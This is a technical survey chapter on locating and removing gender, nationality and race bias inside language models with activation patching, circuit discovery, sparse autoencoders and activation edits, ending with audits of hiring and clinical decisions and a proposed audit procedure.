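Researchers who study language models usually use "bias" to mean a systematic difference in output tied to gender, nationality or race. The studies in this section cover gender and nationality. Each team had to choose prompts, words to count and a point of comparison, and these choices can change which part of the model appears responsible for the bias.

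### Causal mediation analysis of GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adapted a statistical method from medicine. Suppose a drug gives patients a headache and they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin. In a language model, changing a word in the prompt corresponds to giving the drug, and an attention head or neuron corresponds to the aspirin. Later researchers called the test of a component's indirect effect activation patching.

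Vig and colleagues measured bias as a ratio of probabilities and the total effect of a changed word as the relative change in that ratio:

y = p(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / p(stereotypical pronoun)

total effect = y_changed / y_original − 1

After "The nurse said that", the model in the example gives " he" a probability of 3.1% and " she" 22.4%, so their ratio, y, is 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and y is 13.1. The total effect is about 93.

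This number reflects the gender in the meaning of "man" as well as stereotyping. If the model had no preference after "nurse", y_original would be 1 and the total effect would still be 12.1. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still uses this contrast, comparing occupations with "man" or "woman" in one of its tests of circuit discovery.

The ratio also gives some prompts far more weight than others. If a changed word shifts the logit difference by Δ, the total effect is exp(Δ) − 1. Two prompts with shifts of 2 and 6 logits have total effects of 6.4 and 402, so the second almost completely determines their average.

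Across 17 templates and 169 professions, the average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small but only 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect comes from training. Vig and colleagues patched neurons at the profession word, using "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the word's representation at a given layer, not one of the 3,072 units inside an MLP. Patching 4% of these neurons was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of that group came from the embedding and the first layer. These neurons appear early partly because the two prompts differ only in the profession word.

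The neurons' separate effects summed to 4.0, while patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another, but because the effect is measured as a ratio, this gap could appear without any interaction. If 100 neurons each shifted the logit difference by 0.0473, their separate effects would be 0.048 each, or 4.8 in total, and their combined effect would be exp(4.73) − 1, or about 112. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures based on probabilities. Repeating the comparison with logit differences would test for interaction more directly.

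The attention-head experiments used WinoBias, a dataset of sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and copied the resulting attention weights into the original run. Doing this for ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had the same effect as doing it for all of them, and the first six heads that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. The main results use only the 87 of 160 examples with the clearest positive effects. Including the rest lowers the average total effect from 0.25 to 0.12, so the ten-head result applies to sentences where the model is already known to follow the stereotype.

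*What Changed?* (2022) applied the same method to versions of GPT-2 that had been debiased or otherwise fine-tuned. The neuron effects were again concentrated in the first two layers, but the layers containing the most important heads varied between models.

### Pronouns for names and professions

In January 2023, Chris Mathwin, Guillaume Corlouer and colleagues used ACDC at a weekend hackathon to find a preliminary circuit for gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small. Their 100 prompts resembled "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with " he". The corrupted prompts began with "That person" instead of a name.

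In their ACDC paper, Conmy and colleagues describe three stages in the circuit. Head 0.4 and the first MLP process the name. Heads 4.3 and 6.0 then attend to it and bring the information to "is", where the MLP in layer 7 has more incoming connections than any other component. Finally, heads 9.7 and 10.9 carry the result to the end of the sentence. MLPs play a larger part here than in the circuit for indirect object identification.

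One version of the circuit retained 65% of the model's performance with 5% of the combinations of head and token position. Nanda, who judged the hackathon, thought the 5% figure made the circuit look sparser than it was, because most positions probably don't matter. He would have replaced the name with one of the opposite gender instead of "that person", which removes the name as well as its gender. The circuit may therefore include components that only recognise that a name is present. The study also didn't test for stereotypes, since "he" is normally the correct pronoun for Dave.

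Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, returned to professions and compared three search methods in TransformerLens. They used GPT-2 small, 17 templates and 299 professions, with "man" or "woman" in the corrupted prompts. The methods were patching each head separately, ACDC, and a new method called DiffMask+. DiffMask+ learns a value m between 0 and 1 for each head and replaces the head's output h with a mixture:

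h′ = (1 − m)h + m·h_corrupted

Training favours values of m that change the pronoun while affecting few heads and leaving the model's other predictions unchanged. It adjusts all the heads at once, so it doesn't require their effects to be independent.

All three methods selected five of the same heads, and most of the heads they found were in the last four layers. Vig and colleagues had found heads in the middle layers of the same model. Chintam and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the prompts, because WinoBias requires the model to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The interventions also differed, since Vig and colleagues changed where heads attend and Chintam and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs at the last position.

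They then fine-tuned selected parts of the model on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The bias columns below give the share of cases where the model preferred the stereotypical version, so 0.5 means no overall preference. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of more and less stereotypical sentences and covers gender bias beyond occupations. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

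| Parts fine-tuned | Perplexity | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Ten random heads | 27.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Heads from patching or ACDC | 27.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Heads from DiffMask+ | 27.84 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Last four attention layers | 26.67 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Whole model | 34.16 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

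Fine-tuning a few heads did much less damage than fine-tuning the whole model, but this was also true of randomly chosen heads. The heads that the searches found did clearly better than random heads only on CrowS-Pairs, and random heads did slightly better on WinoBias. These results are modest evidence that the searches found the right place to intervene, and they show how much the answer depends on the bias test.

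### Nationality and gender in three models

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, extended the search to nationality and to larger models. They loaded GPT-2 small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2 as HookedTransformers and used edge attribution patching (EAP) to score every edge. They wrote two templates for each kind of bias and filled them with 224 nationalities or 320 professions:

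| Bias | Template | Nonsense replacement | Neutral replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality 1 | "Afghan people are so" | "Abc" | "Emirati" |
| Nationality 2 | "As expected, Afghan people are so" | "Abc" | "Emirati" |
| Gender 1 | "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" | "xyz" | "broadcaster" |
| Gender 2 | "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised" | "xyz" | "broadcaster" |

They chose "Emirati" and "broadcaster" because the models' predictions for these words were the most neutral. However, Vig and colleagues' list, which draws on crowdsourced ratings, includes "broadcaster" among the male professions.

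Both of their measures use the ten most likely next tokens. For nationality, a separate model classifies the completed sentence as positive or negative. For gender, lists of words determine whether a token counts as male or female. With sums over the ten tokens and an average over prompts, the measures are

L₁ = average of (Σ P_positive − Σ P_negative)

L₂ = average of Σ P_positive

where male words count as positive and female words as negative in the gender experiments. Chandna and colleagues used L₂ for their main results because keeping only the important edges usually changed it less than L₁. That is a weak reason, since it favours the measure that makes the circuit look better. L₁ also has twice the range of L₂, so its changes can be larger.

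L₂ has a more serious problem because it can fall simply when the model becomes less likely to predict gendered words. If a model gives male and female words a total probability of 30% each, L₁ is 0 but L₂ is 0.3. If damage to the model then lowers both totals to 10%, L₂ falls by two thirds, although the balance between them hasn't changed.

L₂ also includes any general preference for male words, which GPT-2 small favoured for 293 of the 320 professions on the first gender template. Comparing "doctor" with "broadcaster" removes only some of this preference from the edge scores.

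The nationality results are sensitive to wording. GPT-2 small favoured positive completions for 92 nationalities on the first template and 141 on the second, so adding "As expected," changed the result for at least 49 nationalities. In GPT-2 Large, the number fell from 139 to 69. Llama-2 favoured positive completions for 216 nationalities on both templates, so any conclusion about its negative bias rests on only eight nationalities.

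### How localised the bias is

The paper's removal experiment doesn't support a description as strong as "highly localized", which the abstract applies to bias-related computations. Lowering L₂ by more than 90% required removing the top 40% of edges in GPT-2 small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large. If these are shares of all the edges, as the paper's plot of edge removal implies, they amount to about 13,000 edges in GPT-2 small, 486,000 in GPT-2 Large and 637,000 in Llama-2. The important edges also covered 14 of Llama-2's 32 layers.

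Corrupting so many edges probably removes much more than the model's bias. Chandna and colleagues don't compare the result with that of corrupting the same number of random edges, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is specific to the edges that EAP selected.

A second experiment corrupted far fewer edges: the top 400 in GPT-2 small (1.2% of the total), 1,000 in GPT-2 Large (0.12%) and 3,000 in Llama-2 (0.19%). The table gives the percentage change in bias and in the score on CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences.

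| Template | GPT-2 small, bias | GPT-2 small, grammar | GPT-2 Large, bias | GPT-2 Large, grammar | Llama-2, bias | Llama-2, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality 1 | −35.88 | −22.6 | +8.89 | −3.09 | −9.16 | −2.10 |
| Nationality 2 | −30.37 | −18.13 | −71.30 | −4.67 | −35.40 | −0.01 |
| Gender 1 | −21.85 | −0.66 | −2.87 | −6.43 | −28.84 | −5.70 |
| Gender 2 | −19.86 | −2.55 | −1.15 | −10.00 | −25.00 | −7.08 |

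In GPT-2 small, 1.2% of the edges account for 20–36% of the measured bias, and the rest is spread across a long tail of weaker edges. Results for GPT-2 Large are much less consistent. Corrupting its top edges increased nationality bias on the first template but cut it by 71.30% on the second, although the two templates differ only by the phrase "As expected,". For gender, corrupting the top edges lowered the model's grammar score by a larger percentage than it lowered the bias.

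The side effects of corrupting edges in GPT-2 small depend on the type of bias. Corrupting 400 nationality edges lowered the model's score for recognising names of people and places by 20.40% on the first template and 12.63% on the second. Corrupting 400 gender edges lowered scores by less than 3% on either task. Some of the drop may come from the corruption itself, because the replacement activations for these tasks came from sentences with nouns changed to "XYZ" or words swapped.

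Many of the top edges also look like general-purpose connections. On both nationality templates in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring edge ran from the last MLP to the output. For gender, it ran from the embeddings to the first MLP. Nanda considers that MLP's high score in the name task misleading.

### Overlap and fine-tuning

The top edges for gender and nationality overlapped very little in all three models, and Chandna and colleagues conclude that different types of bias have largely separate circuits. But the top edges for the two nationality templates, one with "As expected," and one without, barely overlapped either. By the same reasoning, the model would have a separate nationality circuit for each template. The predicted word is also usually a pronoun in the gender templates and an adjective in the nationality templates, so the top edges would probably differ even in a model without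 bias.

The two gender templates shared many edges, although one is about a mistake and the other about a miracle. Positive and negative bias of the same type also shared many edges. This overlap fits a mechanism that connects a group with a range of possible words, but it could equally reflect the components the model uses to complete that kind of sentence.

Chandna and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on two datasets, one of positive statements about every country and one of Shakespeare's writing, and repeated the nationality search. The set of important edges changed noticeably in both cases, even though training on Shakespeare left the nationality bias unchanged. A list of biased edges may therefore be out of date after an update unrelated to bias. The paper doesn't report how much the edges differ between two samples of prompts in the same model, so it is uncertain how much of the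 change came from fine-tuning.

### Gender in document ranking

Bias can also affect which documents a search system shows first. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, August 2026) studies five bi-encoders, which turn a query and a document into separate vectors and use their dot product as a relevance score. The dataset has 118 queries for which gender should make no difference. Each comes with a relevant and an irrelevant document in male, female and neutral versions, such as "Why Nursing is a Great Career Choice for Men" and the same text with "Women" or "You". Male versions tended to score higher than female ones, and both tended to score lower than neutral ones.

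Chen and colleagues patched activations from the higher-scoring version of a document into the lower-scoring one. If s is the relevance score, the effect of a patch is

(s_patched − s_low) / √(1 + (s_high − s_low)²)

This formula avoids the instability of the usual normalised score, but its values depend on the size of the gap. Completely closing a gap of 10 scores 0.995, while completely closing a gap of 0.1 scores only 0.0995. Because the patches always run from low to high, the method finds components that are sensitive to gender, whichever version they favour.

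The patches had an effect at the gendered word before the first layer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the signal originates in the embeddings. This follows from the design of the prompts, as with Vig and colleagues' neurons. Path patching was more informative and identified a few heads near the end of most models. In the three models based on DistilBERT, the strongest were heads 3 and 11 of the last layer (5.3 and 5.11). The same two head positions stood out in the last layer of the BERT model. Because DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, these four results aren't fully independent. In the fifth model, MiniLM, the effect was weaker and more widely spread.

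Replacing the heads' outputs with averages reduced the gaps between versions, except in some of the pairs with the largest gaps. In these pairs, the neutral word also appeared in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?". When a document was relevant, the heads attended more to words that matched the query. They apparently carry information about matching terms as well as gender, so switching them off could make the search results worse.

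Chen and colleagues also added a gender direction to the activations. Adding it at the late heads moved the preference towards women or men, depending on the direction's sign. Adding it at the embeddings shrank the gap between versions with either sign, which might be a useful correction or only the effect of adding noise.

### Agreement across the studies

Some of the apparent disagreement about location arises because teams changed different token positions. Prakash and Lee (2024), in *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, tested both the profession word and later positions. They used the professions prompts with Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and took replacement activations from "wrestler" and "nanny", so they compared two stereotypes.

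Patching the MLPs in layers 1 to 5 at the profession word reversed the preferred pronoun in 75% of cases for Llama-3-8B and 73% for Mistral-7B, with fewer reversals for Llama-2-7B. The model usually still wrote about the original profession, as in "The architect yelled that she is a thief". At later positions, patching as many as 100 attention heads did not reverse the preference in any case. Prakash and Lee had to patch the attention output of about 15 to 18 layers to reverse it in most cases for the two Llama models, and more layers for Mistral-7B.

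These results fit a common sequence in which early MLPs add gender associations at the profession word and attention carries them to the position where the model predicts a pronoun. The early neurons found by Vig and colleagues and the late heads found by Chintam and colleagues could both be part of this sequence. The number of heads involved is less settled. Ten heads matched the full attention effect in GPT-2 small, but this is a much smaller model, and the test used filtered WinoBias sentences and didn't require the preferred answer to change.

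The studies also suggest that biased predictions share components with useful ones. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi et al., 2026) tested models from four families on texts that first state a technician's pronoun and then mention a customer with a different one. When the technician comes up again, the model can use the technician's stated pronoun, the most recent pronoun or the stereotypical one. A combination of these three mechanisms accounted for 91–99.5% of the predictions. The directions for the stereotypical and stated pronouns overlapped, while those for the most recent pronoun were more distinct. Trinley and colleagues trained these directions to change the output, so the model may not normally use all of them. But if the overlap is real, removing the stereotype could make a model worse at using a person's stated pronoun.

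The choice between "man" and another occupation as the replacement for "nurse" remains a problem in comparing these studies. With the variables from the earlier patching experiments, a researcher can test how much it matters in a few lines:

```python
drops = {}
for word in ["engineer", "man"]:
    other = model.to_tokens(f"The {word} said that")
    assert other.shape == clean.shape
    _, other_cache = model.run_with_cache(other)
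    drops[word] = clean_diff - patching.get_act_patch_attn_head_out_all_pos(
        model, clean, other_cache, logit_diff)
```

Each result is a 12 by 12 table showing how far the preference for " she" falls when one head's value is replaced with its value from the other prompt. Heads that matter for "engineer" are better candidates for a stereotype about occupations than heads that matter only for "man", which may be responding to the meaning of the word.

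## Removing a located bias and auditing real decisions

Once researchers have found the components behind a biased prediction, they can try to remove the bias by switching those components off. This works only if the model can do without everything else those components do. For example, removing a model's association between nurses and women should leave it able to identify a sister as female.

### Stereotypes and facts in the same neurons

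For *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) built a dataset to test this. Each prompt has a subject that suggests a gender and a missing word that depends on that gender. In "The sister is nice, isn't", the gender is part of the subject's meaning, so "she" is factually correct. In "The nurse is nice, isn't", "she" follows only from a stereotype. Other prompts use first names or ask for the gender directly ("The gender of the nurturing person is?"). The experiments used 6,992 of the dataset's 91,490 prompts.

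Veloso and Schütze first used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour on each kind of prompt. They then measured how well each circuit worked on the other kinds. These are some of the faithfulness scores for Llama:

| Prompts tested | Circuit found on factual nouns | Circuit found on stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun after a factual noun | 0.88 | 0.87 |
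| Pronoun after a stereotyped subject | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Gender of a factual noun | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gender of a stereotyped subject | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The stereotype circuits perform about as well on factual nouns as the circuits found on those nouns. Some of this similarity may come from the corrupted prompts, in which Veloso and Schütze replaced both kinds of subject with an explicitly gendered word. Even the stereotype circuits therefore had to include the parts that process a word's factual gender.

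Their neuron experiments don't depend on corrupted prompts. They ranked MLP neurons by integrated gradients on prompts that ask for the gender of a stereotyped subject, with steps from zero to each neuron's normal value. They then set the highest-ranked neurons to zero. The table shows the results of removing 50 neurons from Llama. Each figure is one answer's share of the three candidate answers' total probability, and the neutral answer is "they" or "person".

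| Prompts | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical, before | 67.66% | 28.90% | 3.43% |
| Stereotypical, after | 47.03% | 23.81% | 29.16% |
| Factual, before | 91.49% | 7.17% | 1.33% |
| Factual, after | 79.86% | 12.38% | 7.77% |

On the stereotypical prompts, the neutral answer gained all of the lost probability, which is reasonable for a nurse of unknown gender. But the ablation also weakened the model's factual answers. The model had preferred the correct gender on every factual prompt, and afterwards it did so on only 89.56% of them. The ratio of the expected gender's probability to the opposite gender's also fell more on factual prompts, from 12.8 to 6.5, than on stereotypical ones, where it fell from 2.3 to 2.0.

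The model had largely stopped using gender at all, which a benchmark that tests only for bias would score as an improvement in fairness. DiFair includes sentences with and without clues to a person's gender. On the sentences without a clue, the gap between the probabilities of masculine and feminine words fell by about two thirds, from 6.48 to 2.23 percentage points. On the sentences with a clue, where the model should prefer one gender, the gap also fell by about two thirds, from 45.57 to 15.30 points.

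In Olmo, removing 50 neurons by setting their activations to zero lowered the expected answer by about 7 points on both stereotypical and factual prompts. Replacing the activations with averages instead lowered it by 13.9 points on stereotypical prompts and 32.5 on factual ones, a much worse side effect on the factual prompts.

Veloso and Schütze also removed only the Llama neurons that ranked highly for stereotypes but not for facts. This had almost no effect, except that the stereotypical answer became very slightly more likely. The neurons with a real effect on stereotypes were therefore mostly ones the model also uses for facts.

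One reason may be that the same words complete both kinds of prompt. Neuron 8077 in Olmo's last layer ranks highly for pronouns after names, factual nouns and stereotyped subjects. When its activation is positive, it lowers the logits of "she", "her" and "woman". Neurons that change the logits of these words will matter however the model arrived at the gender. A stereotype might be easier to isolate earlier, where the model processes the occupation, but choosing neurons by their effect on the answer isn't guaranteed to find that point.

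### Deleting gender from a profession classifier

Some systems don't need gender information for their task, so removing it does less harm. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested this with a classifier that predicts from a short biography whether the person is a professor or a nurse. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession predicted the label equally well, and nothing in the labels indicated which one the classifier should use. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

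Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature affects the classifier's answers, and keep the features with the largest effects as a circuit.
2. Have a person read the passages that activate each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier's final layer on the same one-sided biographies.

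The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Measure | Original classifier | Random features removed | SHIFT | SHIFT and retraining | Trained on balanced data |
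|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, profession | 61.9% | 61.8% | 88.5% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Pythia, gender | 87.4% | 87.5% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Pythia, worst group | 24.4% | 24.4% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemma, profession | 67.7% | 67.3% | 76.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemma, gender | 81.9% | 82.3% | 51.5% | 52.4% | 50.6% |
| Gemma, worst group | 18.2% | 18.0% | 50.0% | 92.9% | 93.1% |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The Gemma version without retraining correctly classified only half of the examples in its worst group.

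These results are consistent with the findings on GKnow. SHIFT could delete factual and stereotypical gender together because neither helps to tell a professor from a nurse. The same deletion in a chatbot could impair its use of pronouns. The method also needs sparse autoencoders for the model in question and a person whose judgements are sound. The test was a favourable case, because it covered two professions that are easy to tell apart without gender information.

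Marks and colleagues abandoned a neuron-based version of SHIFT because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons. But they counted any coordinate of an activation as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about MLP neurons than it seems.

### Hiring and admissions

Decisions about people are harder to test than pronouns because the prompts are long and the relevant cues are often indirect. They are also where a bias does the most damage. Earlier tests of hiring bias mostly used short prompts, and a simple instruction not to discriminate was usually enough to remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions often fail when the prompt is more realistic. (Samuel Marks also led the work on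 SHIFT.)

Their hiring test used 111 real CVs from information technology. They changed the name on each CV to suggest a different race or gender and asked models whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With simple prompts, the gap in interview rates between Black and White applicants stayed around 2 percentage points or less in four open-weight models. Adding Meta's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page raised the gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

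Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White and female over male applicants. Removing all phrases like "from all backgrounds" from Meta's text changed little, so they probably don't explain the direction of the gaps.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' stated reasons for mentions of race or gender, and had GPT-4o review them, but found none. They also looked closely at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet had reversed its decision when the name or gender cue changed. None of the explanations acknowledged the cue's influence.

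They then edited the activations of the four open-weight models. At each layer, they took the average activation for each of two groups, such as prompts with White and Black applicants. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of each coordinate and scaled the result to a length of 1 to get a direction u. With b as the midpoint between the groups' positions along u, the edit replaces an activation v with

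v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If the groups average 4 and 2 along u, every activation ends up at 3. An ordinary ablation would move it to 0. In early trials, this damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. The code below applies the midpoint edit for one attribute in TransformerLens:

```python
def activations(prompts, name):
    rows = []
    for p in prompts:
        _, cache = model.run_with_cache(
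            p, names_filter=lambda n: n == name)
        rows.append(cache[name][0])
    return torch.cat(rows)            # all token positions

def midpoint_edit(name, group_a, group_b):
    a, b = activations(group_a, name), activations(group_b, name)
    u = (a.mean(0) - b.mean(0)) / (torch.cat([a, b]).std(0) + 1e-4)
    u = u / u.norm()
    target = (a.mean(0) + b.mean(0)) @ u / 2
    def edit(v, hook):
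        return v - (v @ u - target).unsqueeze(-1) * u
    return name, edit

hooks = [midpoint_edit(f"blocks.{i}.hook_out", group_a, group_b)
         for i in range(model.cfg.n_layers)]
edited = model.run_with_hooks(new_prompt, fwd_hooks=hooks)
```

The two groups are lists of prompts that differ only in the attribute. Karvonen and Marks used artificial scenarios of about a paragraph each, so the real CVs tested the edit on new material. The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most settings and less than 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the CV had no name that suggested race but listed membership of an alumni network. Unedited models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those of Georgetown and Emory. An edit built from race cues in unrelated scenarios removed most of this gap, which is good evidence that the models were inferring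 race rather than responding only to other differences between the colleges.

Most models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.10 points in Mistral Small, 0.48 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 in Gemma-3 12B. But MMLU is a poor test for the kind of damage Veloso and Schütze found. Karvonen and Marks expected the edited models to keep their general concepts of race and gender, but didn't test whether the models still match pronouns to people correctly.

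Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had much less success on new prompts. They gave two small models invented university and job applicants whose names suggested a race. Gemma 2B Instruct admitted 62.00% of applicants with White names and 49.75% of those with Black names. LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct preferred Asian applicants, and in hiring its acceptance rate for them was over 25 percentage points higher than for White applicants.

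To measure the disparity, they gave the model the same qualifications with a name from each of four groups and took the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions. The average over many applicants, multiplied by 100, is a score from 0 to 50. A model that rejects everyone scores a perfect 0. Some of their anti-bias instructions led to this result, so they also reported the change in the acceptance rate. Other instructions increased the disparity. Telling Gemma not to discriminate in admissions raised its score from 13.54 to 19.60.

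Inside the models, they trained a subspace to represent race. Training copied this part of the activation from one applicant to another and adjusted the subspace until the decision matched the one the model would have made if only the name had changed. In Gemma, the subspace had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions at the last token, and in admissions the copied activation gave the right decision up to 85% of the time. Replacing the subspace's contents with their average over all races had these effects:

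| Task | Score before | Score after | Change in acceptance rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | +5.00 |
| Hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | +2.31 |
| Hiring, with the subspace from admissions | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.25 |
| Admissions, with the profile as a list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.19 |
| Admissions, with race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.50 |

The subspace carried over from admissions to hiring, but not to a new layout of the same task. When the profile was a bulleted list, the edited model accepted fewer than 4% of applicants, so the lower score is meaningless. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire activation worked about as well as averaging the race subspace. In LLaMA, the method reduced the admissions disparity by 32% but failed in hiring and did not carry over to any new setting.

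The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one edit generalised and the other didn't. Karvonen and Marks used much larger models and changed a single direction per attribute at every layer and token. Nguyen and Tan changed a quarter of the dimensions at one layer, just before the answer. Their subspace was trained to change decisions, so it may have picked up part of the decision as well as race, which could explain why acceptance collapsed with a different layout.

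An edit also has to be rechecked for each new model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. OpenAI's models favoured White applicants by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no detectable racial gap in 2026. An auditor who assumed that a new model had the same bias as last year's could correct the new model in the wrong direction.

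### Clinical notes

Earlier work had found that GPT-4 exaggerated the link between some illnesses and patients' gender or race when it invented example patients. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, wanted to find where in the model this happens, but nobody outside OpenAI can patch GPT-4. They used OLMo-7B-Instruct instead and first checked that it behaved similarly. OLMo made 98% of its sarcoidosis patients female, compared with about 64% of real patients in the United States.

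They took the MLP activation at "Male" in "The patient is Male" and patched it into layer 18 at the last token of the illness's name. At normal strength this did little, but at twice the strength or more, every patient the model invented was male. The signal also worked outside medicine. An activation from "prostate", scaled up fivefold, changed the pronoun in 25 of 26 new sentences about nurses, secretaries and other professions. Race was less localised. Patches in both early and middle layers affected it, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better than patching one.

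Ahsan and colleagues then used patching to measure bias rather than remove it. They took hospital notes for patients with anxiety, removed the words that revealed gender, and patched in "male" or "female" before asking whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model gave a positive answer 3.5 percentage points more often for women. In a similar experiment on race, the gap was 8.25 points, with Black patients judged at higher risk than White ones. Both figures varied considerably across four wordings of the question.

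When the prompt stated the patient's race instead, the gap was only 4.3 points. Patching could reveal a bias that the model suppresses when race is explicit, but the patched runs also doubled the activations' normal strength and worded the question differently. The larger figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how the model would treat real patients.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for racial signals in two Gemma 2 models. Only 4.3% of the hospital notes they used mentioned race. The feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Strengthening it raised the share of patients considered at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter model and 80 points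 in the 9-billion-parameter model. Strengthening features for White patients had little effect. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

Removing the feature reduced bias on a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%. Ahsan and Wallace found that the method did not reliably reduce bias on more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from clinical notes. Karvonen and Marks found the reverse, so a method's success or failure on artificial prompts is a poor guide to how it will perform on realistic tasks.

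*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) tested individual neurons. Three models had to infer a patient's race from a sentence that mentioned only a language or country. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Hu and colleagues picked neurons in the last four layers whose output vectors aligned with a probe for race, and made their activations strongly negative. Doing this to neurons linked to explicit racial terms corrected about 80% of Llama's main type of error, 75% of Mistral-7B's and all of Qwen2.5-7B's. Neurons linked to countries and languages had a weaker effect, and stronger interventions made Qwen answer "Unknown" in 63% of cases.

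The intervention tests covered only notes that the models had misclassified. Suppressing the neurons that promote "Asian" will naturally reduce wrong answers of "Asian", but it could also remove correct ones. The models were guessing patients' race, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons affect medical decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

### An audit procedure

These studies suggest an order of work for an auditor who has a model's weights:

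1. Measure outcomes first, with the full prompt that the real system uses, including company text and the required answer format. Change one cue at a time, and record acceptance rates as well as gaps. Small gaps need many pairs. If changing the name reverses the decision for 10% of applications, detecting a gap of 2 percentage points takes about 2,000 pairs (for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level).
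2. Before looking inside the model, set aside some prompts for the final test. They should include a new layout, a new job or illness, and a different kind of cue, such as colleges instead of names.
3. Locate the signal by patching activations between paired applications in both directions.
4. Intervene on the signal. Compare the result with a random direction or set of neurons of the same size, and with a plain instruction not to discriminate.
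5. Repeat the outcome test on the prompts set aside in step 2. Then test factual gender, if the edit involves gender, along with general knowledge and an unrelated task.
6. Report every setting, including those where the edit failed or the model began to reject everyone. Give the exact model version, and repeat the audit after an update, since Chandna and colleagues found that even training on Shakespeare changed which edges seemed important.

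The first step shows whether a name changes the decision, and no internal evidence can overrule that result. Steps 3 to 5 test an explanation of the cause. If an edit built from names also closes a gap between colleges, the auditor has evidence that the model was inferring race from the college. Comparing outcomes alone could not show this. Internal tests can also expose a cue that the model's stated reasons omit, as in the hiring and clinical studies, where reading only those reasons would have falsely reassured an auditor.

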